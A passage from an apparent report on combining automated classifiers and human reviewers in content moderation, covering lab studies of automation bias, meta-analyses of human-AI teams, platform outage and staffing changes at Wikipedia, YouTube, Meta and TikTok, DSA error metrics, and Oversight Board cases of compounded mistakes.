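GPT-3's arguments that harmless tweets were hateful were more persuasive than its arguments that they were harmless. For hateful tweets, the false arguments were much weaker. Going by these ratings, a model of this kind would more easily persuade someone to remove a harmless tweet than to leave up a hateful one. When the researchers had GPT-3 reason step by step, its true and false arguments about harmless tweets were almost equally persuasive.

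The 20% figure does not predict how a working tool would perform, because GPT-3 was told to argue for the wrong answer, whereas a classifier would give misleading explanations only when its own verdict was wrong. The original three annotators had also disagreed on half the tweets, so some of the "misclassifications" were probably defensible. Showing people the case for both answers reduced the risk of misleading them, but would give a moderator twice as much to read.

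Professional moderators held steady in one experiment, while crowd workers in the other did not. We cannot attribute this difference to training alone, because the moderators saw short tags, the crowd workers saw written arguments, and the two groups judged different posts. Testing professionals with persuasive but wrong arguments would help separate these explanations.

### Choosing in advance what the classifier may decide

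Reviewers can also look at how a classifier handles different kinds of posts and decide beforehand which kinds it may act on, rather than ruling on each post themselves. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested this arrangement with 240 crowd workers.

Each person wrote at least ten keyword rules. A rule reported a comment only if the comment contained the keyword and the classifier judged it toxic. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules, like those volunteer moderators use on Reddit, which report every comment containing the word. Participants could test ideas by searching a collection of comments, and those working with the classifier could see its verdicts. Participants earned a bonus for toxic comments their rules reported and lost money for harmless ones.

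Half the participants worked with comments from Wikipedia, on which the researchers had trained the classifier. The other half worked with comments from Reddit, where the classifier did much worse. Even at a very strict threshold, only 58% of the Reddit comments it called toxic really were. The researchers had once tried a version of it in a Reddit community, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised so many false alarms.

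On Wikipedia, the classifier alone was more precise than ordinary keyword rules, meaning that a larger share of the comments it reported were toxic, and adding the participants' rules made it more precise still. One useful keyword was "you", because the classifier was good at detecting when the word was part of a personal attack. An ordinary rule would have reported every comment containing it.

On Reddit, the participants' rules again made the classifier more precise, but not more precise than ordinary keyword rules. Seeing the classifier's output may have misled some participants. Swear words that reliably signalled abuse on Wikipedia were often harmless on Reddit. The word "fuck" was among the ten most popular choices in every group that saw the classifier's verdicts, but not in the group that worked without them. One group that saw the verdicts also saw a list of the words that most often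 drove them, and its rules taken together were less precise than the ordinary ones. A bad rule can do more damage than one wrongly accepted flag, because it applies to every comment that matches it.

Conditional delegation removes a comment only when both layers agree, so it can only add to the classifier's misses. Toxic comments that match no keyword stay up unless someone reviews them separately. Lai and colleagues did not measure those misses. They assumed, as many volunteer moderators do, that avoiding false alarms mattered more than finding every toxic comment.

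### When combinations beat the better of the two

Individual experiments like these can produce different results because their tasks and tools differ. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

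On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. An organisation that cared only about the measured outcome would therefore have done better, on average, to use only the stronger of the two.

When people were better than the AI, combining the two outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

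Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same design for several tasks. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The advice improved their judgement, but they still changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In another, people had to identify birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong.

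Moderation is among the tasks with the poorest results. Human-machine combinations did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.27 standard deviations, when people chose from a fixed set of options, such as keeping or removing a post. They did somewhat better than either partner alone when people created something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could have been due to chance.

The pattern implies that reviewers should help a platform most on the kinds of posts they judge more accurately than the classifier. Where the classifier is more accurate, giving a reviewer the final say may make decisions worse. To know which applies, a platform would have to measure the accuracy of both on each kind of post, and the earlier comparisons showed that the result can depend on whose judgement is treated as correct.

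Two popular improvements, explaining the AI's answer and showing how confident it was, made no significant difference in these experiments. Showing confidence has also been suggested as a safeguard for AI in mammography.

Most of those experiments predate current language models. A follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, people working with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations, so more capable systems have not closed the gap.

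People and AI tended to do better together when they handled different parts of the task. This fits with conditional delegation, although the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. In this analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. They had made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, so the evidence on them is unsettled.

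Another weakness of the follow-up is that AI agents found the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also used a second AI from a different model family as a check, but acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors.

### What the experiments leave out

Several of the moderation experiments used crowd workers, and the 2026 analysis found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants did. These experiments may therefore understate how much a classifier could help trained moderators and, if the Snapchat results are typical, overstate how easily it would mislead them.

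The experiments often used artificial rates of violations and machine errors. Half of the City University cases were cancers, a far higher share than in ordinary screening, and the program failed on two-thirds of them. In the Snapchat experiment, 90% of the posts broke a rule. People adjust their behavior to how often they expect a violation and how often the machine fails, so the size of these effects will not carry over directly to a review queue.

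Most participants worked with the machine only briefly. At 18 seconds a post, the Snapchat moderators spent about 12 hours on the task, far less than a moderator spends with a tool on the job. Over months, a moderator might learn which flags to distrust, but might also stop looking for what the tool has missed.

None of the moderation experiments tested a production quota or hours spent looking at distressing material. Alberdi and colleagues list time pressure among the causes of missed targets, and it varies widely between workplaces. The moderators in the documentary *The Cleaners* had about a second and a half for each image. At that speed, a moderator has little chance to notice that a flag is wrong, however sceptical she is of the machine.

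## What happened when platforms removed or added a layer

Several platforms have lost or gained a whole layer of moderation, and their records show how this affected real posts under real workloads. Laboratory experiments can't show this, though they can control who sees the automated system's decision. Most of the platforms changed other things at the same time, which makes the effect of the layer hard to separate from the rest.

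### Four outages of a Wikipedia bot

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles or revert someone else's edit, which restores the earlier version. The bot ClueBot NG uses machine learning to recognise vandalism and reverts it without human approval. In the first half of 2011, it went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these outages as natural experiments.

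While the bot was down, editors took almost twice as long, on average, to revert a damaging edit. They also reverted a significantly smaller share of edits at first, but eventually dealt with the rest. People and other tools could therefore find what the bot normally found, so its absence caused delays more than permanent misses.

A delay can still do harm. On an article with 600 readers an hour, about ten people would see an insult that the bot removed after one minute, while 1,200 would see one that an editor removed after two hours. The doubling in removal time also includes edits that the bot would never have caught, so the vandalism it normally handled probably stayed up for much more than twice as long.

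Editors could take over because the bot had never controlled which edits they saw. Wikipedia lists recent edits on a public page, and editors can follow changes to particular articles. If a classifier fills a platform's review queue, an outage would leave reviewers with little except users' reports.

The bot's work was also relatively easy for people to do. Communities typically trust fully automatic tools only with the most clear-cut misbehaviour (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021, *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*). The outages are therefore weak evidence about whether people could replace a program that finds violations they struggle to recognise. A count of reverts also misses vandalism that nobody noticed.

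### YouTube without most of its reviewers

YouTube lost much of its human layer in 2020, when the pandemic sent many reviewers home. Its software normally flags videos and people decide whether to remove them. Reviewers find no violation in millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). With fewer reviewers, the company chose to let software remove more videos without review, knowing that some would be permitted ones. Limiting removals to what the remaining staff could check would have left more violations online.

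In the second quarter of 2020, the first full quarter under this policy, YouTube removed 11.4 million videos, up from 6.1 million the quarter before, according to Tubefilter (2020). YouTube said in its post that removals more than doubled, but these totals show an increase of 87%. MyJoyOnline (2020) reported the number of appeals, and YouTube reported the share that succeeded. The table also includes a later quarter, from the March 2025 version of Google's *Transparency Report*.

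| | First quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 9.5 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 | 482,453 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 160,000 | 72,301 |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% | 15% |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 | 8 |

YouTube lost reviewers and began removing content more broadly at the same time, so the rise in the overturn rate from 25% to 50% can't be attributed to the loss of reviewers alone. In violent extremism and child safety, the company deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals of content that its systems suspected in these areas more than tripled. If YouTube had been more cautious about removals, the same loss of reviewers would have led to more missed violations, and the overturn rate might hardly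 have changed.

YouTube also added staff to handle appeals quickly, and for many videos the appeal was the first human review. In an ordinary quarter, appeals staff more often check a colleague's decision. An overturn rate of 25% for mostly human decisions and one of 50% for many purely automatic ones therefore measure different things.

Creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and nobody knows how many of the others were mistakes. The 160,000 reinstated videos were 1.4% of removals. If creators had appealed every removal and half the appeals had succeeded, YouTube would have restored 5.7 million videos. The number of wrongful removals is probably between these two figures, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but that range is too wide to be very useful.

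Many creators had little reason to complain, because YouTube mostly did not issue strikes (penalties against a channel) for videos it removed without human review, and about three-quarters of the removed videos had ten or fewer views.

Reviewers normally clear millions of flagged videos, which is a better clue to what they contribute. YouTube has not said how many such videos it removed that spring, but total removals rose by 5.3 million, so appeals may have corrected only a small part of the extra mistakes. By September, YouTube was bringing back more reviewers, and its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that machines could not be as precise as people.

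The later quarter shows that an overturn rate can be misleading on its own. The rate was 15%, well below the 25% of early 2020, but creators appealed almost twice as large a share of removals, and YouTube reinstated slightly more videos per 1,000 removed. An overturn rate can fall because decisions improve or because more people with weak cases appeal.

The way appeals are counted can also change the rate. Creators have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals and reinstatements in a given quarter are for removals from the previous quarter. In June 2020, Google stopped including appeals against measures other than removal, such as age restrictions, and corrected its reinstatement figures for late 2019.

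### Facebook and Instagram without appeals

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020, but it could not always offer appeals, which removed much of the evidence about its mistakes.

In the first quarter, Instagram removed about a million images as child nudity or sexual exploitation, and users successfully appealed 16,200 of its decisions. In the second quarter, it removed about half a million and restored ten, but as EFF pointed out, it recorded no appeals. The number of restorations therefore doesn't measure how accurate the removals were.

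EFF also compared how often the two services restored posts they had removed as alleged terrorist content. Instagram restored 70 of more than 380,000 posts, while Facebook restored 533,000 of 8.7 million. EFF attributed the difference to the availability of appeals, but it also reported that none of the 533,000 restorations followed an appeal.

Rosen (2020), who was in charge of integrity at Facebook, suggests another possible reason in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. He wrote that users who could not appeal could still say they disagreed, and that staff reviewed many of these cases. Facebook may also have found a large batch of errors and reversed them itself.

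The company also lost a measure of how much violating content it missed. That quarter it prioritized removing harmful posts and did not calculate how much adult nudity or graphic violence users saw.

Facebook removed less content in areas where it depended heavily on human reviewers. It acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury, down from 1.7 million the quarter before, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). Rosen explained that reviewers judge these posts and also help improve the software that finds copies of them. Losing reviewers could weaken the automated layer too. But the figure had already fallen from 5 million at the end of 2019, mostly before the reviewers left, so their absence cannot explain the whole decline.

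Over the same months, Facebook's hate speech removals rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Rosen credited better automated detection in English and expanded automation in languages including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. The extra removals may have been correct, but outsiders had little way to check because appeals were curtailed.

### Machine flags on 23 Wikipedias

Wikipedia also provides a cleaner test of adding a layer. TeBlunthuis and colleagues studied RCFilters, a tool that puts coloured flags beside recent edits, on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning system called ORES scores each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be damaging. RCFilters labels an edit "maybe damaging", "likely damaging" or "very likely damaging" if its score passes one of three thresholds. A person still decides whether to revert the edit.

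The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compared edits that scored just below a threshold with edits that scored just above it, never more than 0.03 away. Edits with such similar scores should be almost equally likely to be damaging, but only one group is flagged. If editors revert that group much more often, the flag is the likely cause. Comparing all flagged edits with all unflagged ones would show very little about the flag's effect, because the flagged edits are worse.

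In simplified form, their model is:

log-odds of a revert = trend in the score + τ × flag

The flag equals 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The trend can have a different slope on each side, and each language edition has its own starting level. The remaining jump at the threshold is τ. For "maybe damaging", τ was 1.23, so the flag multiplied the odds of a revert by about 3.4.

| Editor | Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above |
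|---|---|---|---|
| All | Maybe damaging | 6% | 17% |
| All | Likely damaging | 25% | 47% |
| All | Very likely damaging | 73% | 80% |
| Unregistered | Maybe damaging | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Registered | Maybe damaging | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Unregistered | Likely damaging | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Registered | Likely damaging | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Registered, no user page | Maybe damaging | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| Registered, with user page | Maybe damaging | 4.0% | 7.4% |

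Unregistered editors appear under an internet address instead of a username, and other editors tend to distrust them. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, people reverted their edits about twice as often as registered editors' edits with similar scores. Just above it, the two rates were almost equal. The flag seems to have drawn attention to damaging edits that people had overlooked because the author looked trustworthy.

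Bias in ORES is unlikely to explain this. The system overestimates how often unregistered editors do damage, so at the same score their edits should, if anything, be better than those of registered editors.

However, the flags widened one disparity of this kind. Committed Wikipedians usually create a user page, so a missing page suggests a newcomer. At the lowest threshold, people treated unflagged edits by users with and without a page almost alike. The flag increased the revert rate by 12.5 percentage points for users without a page, but by only 3.4 for users with one.

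These jumps may have occurred because editors became stricter with flagged edits, or because the absence of a flag reassured them about the rest, as the absence of marks seems to have reassured some readers of mammograms. Editors did not follow the flags automatically, since they left about half of the edits just above the "likely damaging" threshold in place. The results for "very likely damaging" are less reliable because some editions run bots that revert edits at that threshold.

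TeBlunthuis and colleagues checked whether the extra reverts were justified by counting how often a third editor undid them. For edits by unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold, and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging". They found no clear change at the lowest threshold, or at any threshold for registered editors without user pages.

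The researchers took the decline as evidence of fewer false positives. If the flags directed people to edits that were damaging, others would have had less reason to object to the reverts. But the third editor could see the same flag, and may have let a bad revert stand because the flag made it look justified. Automation bias could therefore have contributed to the decline even if the reverts were no more accurate.

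The share of reverts that people undo can also fall while the number rises. At the "likely damaging" threshold, editors reverted about 335 of every 1,000 unregistered edits without the flag and 502 with it. Multiplying these figures by the percentage of reverts contested in each case gives roughly 10 contested reverts per 1,000 edits without the flag and 14 with it. The flags may therefore have led editors to revert more good edits, even though a slightly smaller share of reverts was contested.

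Judges could settle this by assessing a sample of reverts without seeing the flag or the author. Wikipedia volunteers already label ORES's training data through an interface that hides the author's status. The study cannot show whether RCFilters changed the overall number of reverts, because reverting varied too much over time to compare the periods before and after its launch.

### Fewer removals and more language models at Meta

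Meta has removed automated layers and added new ones since January 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. The company then audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and raised the thresholds of others. In some cases, it also required several layers of review before removing a post.

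Meta said that these steps halved the number of mistakes in the United States between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of March 2025. By August, its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

These are reductions in the number of mistakes, and Social Media Today objected that a platform will make fewer mistakes if it removes less. If it cuts its removals from a million to half a million and 15% are still wrong, wrongful removals fall from 150,000 to 75,000 even though its judgement hasn't improved. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges that the count rises and falls with the amount of enforcement.

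Meta also changed what counted as a violation. In January 2025, it announced an end to several restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. The earlier and later mistakes were therefore not all judged against the same rules.

Moderation seems to have missed slightly more harmful content after the changes. Bullying and harassment went from 0.06–0.07% of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in such posts. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and Meta gave its efforts to reduce mistakes as one reason. We would expect higher thresholds and extra confirmation to reduce mistaken removals but miss more violations. We cannot tell how much the extra review contributed, because Meta introduced it alongside the other changes.

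The company was also using language models to take posts out of review queues when it was highly confident that the posts broke no rules. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but they cannot correct the error when a model wrongly clears a post.

By March 2026, Meta was reporting that in early tests, new AI systems caught more than twice as many adult sexual solicitation violations as human reviewers did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Lowering the threshold for flagging content could not produce both improvements on its own, so the result, if sound, suggests that the new systems were better at telling violations from acceptable content. In another test, a system stopped 5,000 daily attempts to steal login details, which no review team had caught.

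The second result is more informative about how the layers work together, because it concerns violations that people had missed. Neither test shows how many violations the AI would miss but reviewers would catch, which a platform needs to know before it removes the reviewers. Meta also reported these figures itself, without giving the number of cases tested, and it may have chosen the areas where its systems did best.

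Meta estimates precision, the share of removals that were correct, for its whole moderation process. In late 2025, it put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% to roughly 8% on Instagram and hardly changed on Facebook. Meta has not said how much of the improvement came from language models.

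According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff estimate precision by labeling a sample of removed posts under Meta's policies. Sometimes two people label the same post and a third settles any disagreement. This labeling can expose careless decisions and badly tuned classifiers, but not a mistake in the policy itself, as in the "napalm girl" case.

The overall figure also depends heavily on spam. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than ten million posts for violence and incitement. If it got 92% of 300 million spam removals right but only 60% of 8 million removals for violence, its overall precision would still be 91%. Meta calculates separate rates for different violations when it estimates its total number of wrongful removals, which came to more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025.

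Meta credits language models, which it said it used to close gaps in enforcement, with reducing the amount of adult nudity missed on Facebook. Adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta had also begun using AI tools to measure violations, so some of the fall could come from the change in measurement.

The new systems are still at risk of sudden technical failure. For a brief period in late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. Meta did not say which layer detected the bug.

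### TikTok with fewer moderators

TikTok has cut the human layer more visibly. It had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Over those six months it removed about 104 million items, 94.1% of them through automated systems without human review.

TikTok's published accuracy figures seem to show that its decisions became worse. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, slightly above the 99.12% of the previous half-year. The figure for the second half was 97.6%, so the error rate would have tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%, while the workforce was shrinking.

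But the figures measure different things. The 99.2% describes TikTok's "moderation systems", while the 97.6% covers only automated decisions. Global Dating Insights reported that TikTok also began counting removed comments in the second half of 2025. Comments may be harder or easier to classify automatically than videos. The apparent rise in errors is therefore weak evidence about the staff cuts, and the earlier stability does not prove that the cuts were harmless.

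Even a low error rate affects many people at this scale. If 2.4% of automated removals were still wrong in the first half of 2026, TikTok would have wrongly removed about 2.3 million items in the EU without anyone reviewing them first.

Reinstatements provide a rough check on the 97.6% accuracy that TikTok reported for automated decisions in the EU. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8%, twice the 2.4% error rate in the EU. The worldwide figure covers only videos and includes human decisions, so both could be correct. But anyone who quotes only the EU figure will probably underestimate how often TikTok reverses a removal.

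### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires companies to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency* explains. In 2026 platforms began using a common template, which makes the volume of their decisions easier to compare, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*. Kieran Maynard writes that the template covers accuracy, precision and recall for each service and language.

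These three rates can differ widely for the same classifier. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 posts break a rule, and a classifier removes 800 posts, of which 720 break the rule and 80 don't.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct removals as a share of all removals | 90% |
| Recall | Violations removed as a share of all violations | 72% |
| Accuracy | Correct decisions as a share of all posts | 99.6% |

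A program that removed nothing would be 99% accurate, because 99% of the posts are permitted. Some companies also use "accuracy" to mean the share of removals that are correct, which is properly called precision. A reader who sees "99% accurate" needs to know whether the calculation covers all posts or only those the platform acted on.

Of the three, only recall directly shows what share of violations a classifier misses. It is also the hardest to measure, because the platform has to sample posts that no layer flagged.

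Measured precision depends on how the platform checks its removals. If it treats a removal as correct unless someone overturns it, every mistake that nobody contests counts as correct. Meta reversed 4.1% of its automated removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, but its worldwide sampling a few months later suggested that about one removal in ten was wrong. The two figures cover different regions and periods, and the sample includes human decisions. Still, one would expect a gap in this direction if many wrongly removed posts were never restored.

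Even if these rates were accurate, they would not show how much a second layer helps, because that depends on how often it makes the same errors as the classifier. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the template also records how many decisions platforms reverse after complaints. That figure covers only the decisions that users contest.

EU users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the platform. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving large platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. The same moderation system could easily produce both this figure and Meta's 4.1%, because the 52% is a share of the few disputes that users pursued unusually far, while the 4.1%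 is a share of all Meta's automated removals in the EU.

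## Documented cases in which one layer repeated or spread the other's mistake

Published error rates combine the work of several layers, so they do not show which layer made a mistake or how the next one responded. A few individual cases are documented in enough detail to show both. Most of this documentation comes from Meta's Oversight Board, the press, or a consultancy that examined Meta's internal data.

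### A cartoon in a matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police, with three officers beating a person on the ground and the words "Bolillo y Pata" (baton and kick). Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the comment, which had received three views and no reports.

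According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a human reviewer mistakenly added a cartoon to a matching bank for criminal organisations, and the software then removed identical images across Facebook. Meta can set a bank to scan existing posts as well as new uploads, which would explain how the software reached an old comment.

Meta had two safeguards against this. Two reviewers must agree before an image is added to this type of bank. Either two people misjudged the cartoon or the safeguard did not work as Meta described it, and the Board's decision does not settle which. Meta also has software that raises an alert when many users successfully appeal the removal of a banked image. It sent an alert to an engineering team around the time the comment disappeared, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board brought the case to Meta's attention. The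 Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the staff responsible for re-reviewing the image.

Meanwhile, users had appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 of those appeals, or 98%. The reviewers who heard them were almost always right, but each decided only whether to restore a single post. The bank entry stayed in place, so the software would still remove the next copy anyone uploaded. Only the alert linked the appeals to the bank, and somebody had to act on it for the entry to be corrected.

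The share of removed cartoon posts that appeals restored depends on how many affected users did not appeal. Meta gave the Board the total number of removals but barred it from publishing the figure, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. If users had appealed 5% of the removals, for example, the total would have been 4,300, and successful appeals would have restored fewer than one in twenty of the removed posts. Meta restored the remaining posts and cancelled the related penalties only after the Board selected the case.

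The user whose case reached the Board was among the five who lost. Meta upheld that removal under a different rule, against inciting violence, and later conceded that both decisions were wrong. A bank entry could in principle cause such a mistake. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Board that moderators who learn that a post matches banked material may be more inclined to remove it, and Meta confirmed that its banks can provide guidance to reviewers. We do not know whether the appeal reviewers saw such guidance here. If they did, it swayed very few of them, but because we do not know, the 98% is not evidence that reviewers resist automation bias.

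The Board urged Meta to reassess banked items that attract many successful appeals. It also asked Meta to limit how long a wrong entry stays in a bank after an alert, and to publish how often its banks contain permitted material. By June 2023, Meta had described several changes. Some teams were using an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action against a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals. Some established banks had a process for pulling out items with high appeal rates within 48 hours so staff could consider reviewing them again. When staff find that an image is permitted, they move it to an "ignore" bank to prevent further removals.

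The circuit breaker addresses the failure in the Colombian case most directly, because it pauses removals even if nobody reads the alert. Meta said it expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker, but did not promise it for every bank.

Meta refused to publish the banks' error rates, arguing that they would give an incomplete picture because a later step may correct an earlier error. That is a fair objection to treating a bank's error rate as that of the whole process. The bank's own rate still matters, because in the cartoon case the later step restored 210 posts but left in place the bank entry that kept causing the removals.

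Matching can also fail when no reviewer has made a mistake. In the first quarter of 2022, Meta restored more than 413,000 items that a bug in its matching technology had wrongly flagged, as the Center for Democracy & Technology noted. Meta said in 2023 that some of its teams were working on a tool to tell technical mistakes from human ones.

### An artwork that two reviewers called hate speech

In August 2021, an artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, an Indigenous North American art form in which woven shells record stories and agreements. The belt commemorated the children of a former residential school in Kamloops, Canada, where an Indigenous community had announced that May that it had found unmarked graves. The title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", quoted a slogan that summed up the policy behind such schools. The artist explained the history and wrote that their "sole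 purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

In the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* case, Meta's software flagged a post, a reviewer removed it, and a second reviewer upheld the removal on appeal. The software's role was too limited to make this a clear case of people deferring to a machine. According to the Board, one classifier marked the post as possible hate speech without much confidence, and another predicted that many people would see it. Because widely shared hate speech can do more harm, the system sent the post to a person instead of removing it.

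Meta could not explain why both reviewers got it wrong, since its moderators do not record their reasons. The mistakes may have had a common cause in Meta's internal guidance. Meta told moderators to lean towards removing hate speech when the author's intent was unclear, and warned that even a clear statement of intent would not always be enough. It also gave them little help in recognising quotations that condemn the speech they quote. There is less evidence that the reviewers assumed a post in the hate speech queue probably was hate speech, though they may have. The Board's account does not mention that they saw the classifier's prediction.

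Unfamiliarity with Canadian history does not fully explain the mistake either. Both reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region, but Meta told the Board that a reviewer did not need to know the history to apply the rule correctly, because the post itself stated its purpose. In its decision, the Board still asked Meta to test whether reviewers' location affects their accuracy. Meta had restored the post after the Board selected the case.

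The Board also asked Meta to study whether reviewers are more accurate when they know that a user has contested the original decision. Meta (2023) responded by describing a June 2018 experiment in which reviewers knew this and could also read the user's comments. Only 2% of the comments supported overturning the decision. That result measures how useful the comments were, not the reviewers' accuracy. Because reviewers had the comments and also knew the decision was contested, the experiment as Meta describes it cannot isolate the effect of either.

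In December 2020, Meta tried letting users choose a reason for their appeal from a menu, such as Facebook having misunderstood the context, and add an explanation. It reported that extra context could affect the outcome, but gave no figures. More context might not have helped in the wampum belt case, because the artist had already explained the context in the post.

Meta also explained in its response why nobody knows how common this mistake is. Measuring it would require a sample of permitted posts that quote hate speech, but neither Meta's reviewers nor its software label posts that way. Asking reviewers to record why they leave a post up would take time from reviewing other posts, so policy experts would have to find and label a large enough sample themselves. In 2022, Meta was still considering whether that was feasible.

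### Medical photographs on Google accounts

In February 2021, two fathers, one in San Francisco and one in Houston, photographed infections on their small children's genitals at the request of medical professionals. Google's software wrongly flagged the photographs as child abuse material. The company disabled the fathers' accounts and reported them to the authorities. Kashmir Hill of the *New York Times* made the cases public in August 2022.

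People at Google upheld the software's mistaken flag before the police became involved, according to EFF and a later article by Hill. In a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, Hill wrote that an algorithm had flagged the images and human moderators had then judged that they broke Google's rules.

The San Francisco father, called Mark in the reports, had taken the pictures for an emergency video consultation. According to Gizmodo, a nurse had asked for them in advance, and Google disabled his account two days after he took them. He appealed and lost. The San Francisco police then investigated and found "no crime committed", but Google still refused to restore the account when he sent it their finding. Hill later told Pixel Envy that neither father got his account back, though one recovered some data that Google had given the police.

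Google's moderators may have confirmed the flag without deferring to the software. Someone who sees only the photograph, and does not know about the nurse's request, has much the same information as the classifier and can easily make the same mistake. That does not explain the whole case, though, because EFF writes that Google employees also looked through Mark's other photographs of family and friends. Google later considered the police finding that the accusation was wrong and did not accept it, even though it was strong new evidence that had not been available at any earlier layer.

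Google flagged the two fathers within a day of each other. EFF suggested that this might be a coincidence, or that the software or the human review might have had a flaw that was especially serious at the time. Such a flaw could have affected many more people, but two cases are not enough to show that one existed.

These cases don't show how often the process fails either. In 2021, Google made more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled over 270,000 accounts as a result, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022). If one in a thousand of those closures had been a mistake, about 270 people would have been affected. The true share could be far lower or higher.

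In *Does Google accuse you of child abuse?*, EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, cites Mark's case against policymakers who expect a "human fail safe" to catch the software's errors. The case shows that this safeguard can fail, but EFF gives an example in which reviewers did not accept all of the software's matches. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn's software matched files on 75 accounts with known abuse material, and the people who checked them confirmed only 31. However, EFF's description implies that LinkedIn had reported the other 44 accounts to the authorities anyway.

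Google now promises that staff will review all newly identified abuse material before the company acts, and that users can appeal twice, adding information the second time. The first promise would not have protected the fathers, because staff had already reviewed their photographs. A second appeal might have helped if the reviewer had been willing to give weight to a doctor's request or a police report.

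### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

A classifier can also mislead reviewers by selecting which posts they see. In May 2021, protests over evictions in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, and civil-society groups complained that Meta was restricting Palestinian speech. After the Oversight Board called for an independent investigation of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR's September 2022 report found wrongful removals and missed violations in both languages, but more wrongful removals per user in Arabic and more missed violations in Hebrew.

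Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew, so its software detected potentially violating posts at a much higher rate in Arabic. BSR attributed part of the gap to Meta's rules on dangerous organisations, which reflect American law on terrorist groups and affect Arabic speakers more. Hebrew-speaking reviewers could not make up for the missing classifier when nobody reported a post. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks.

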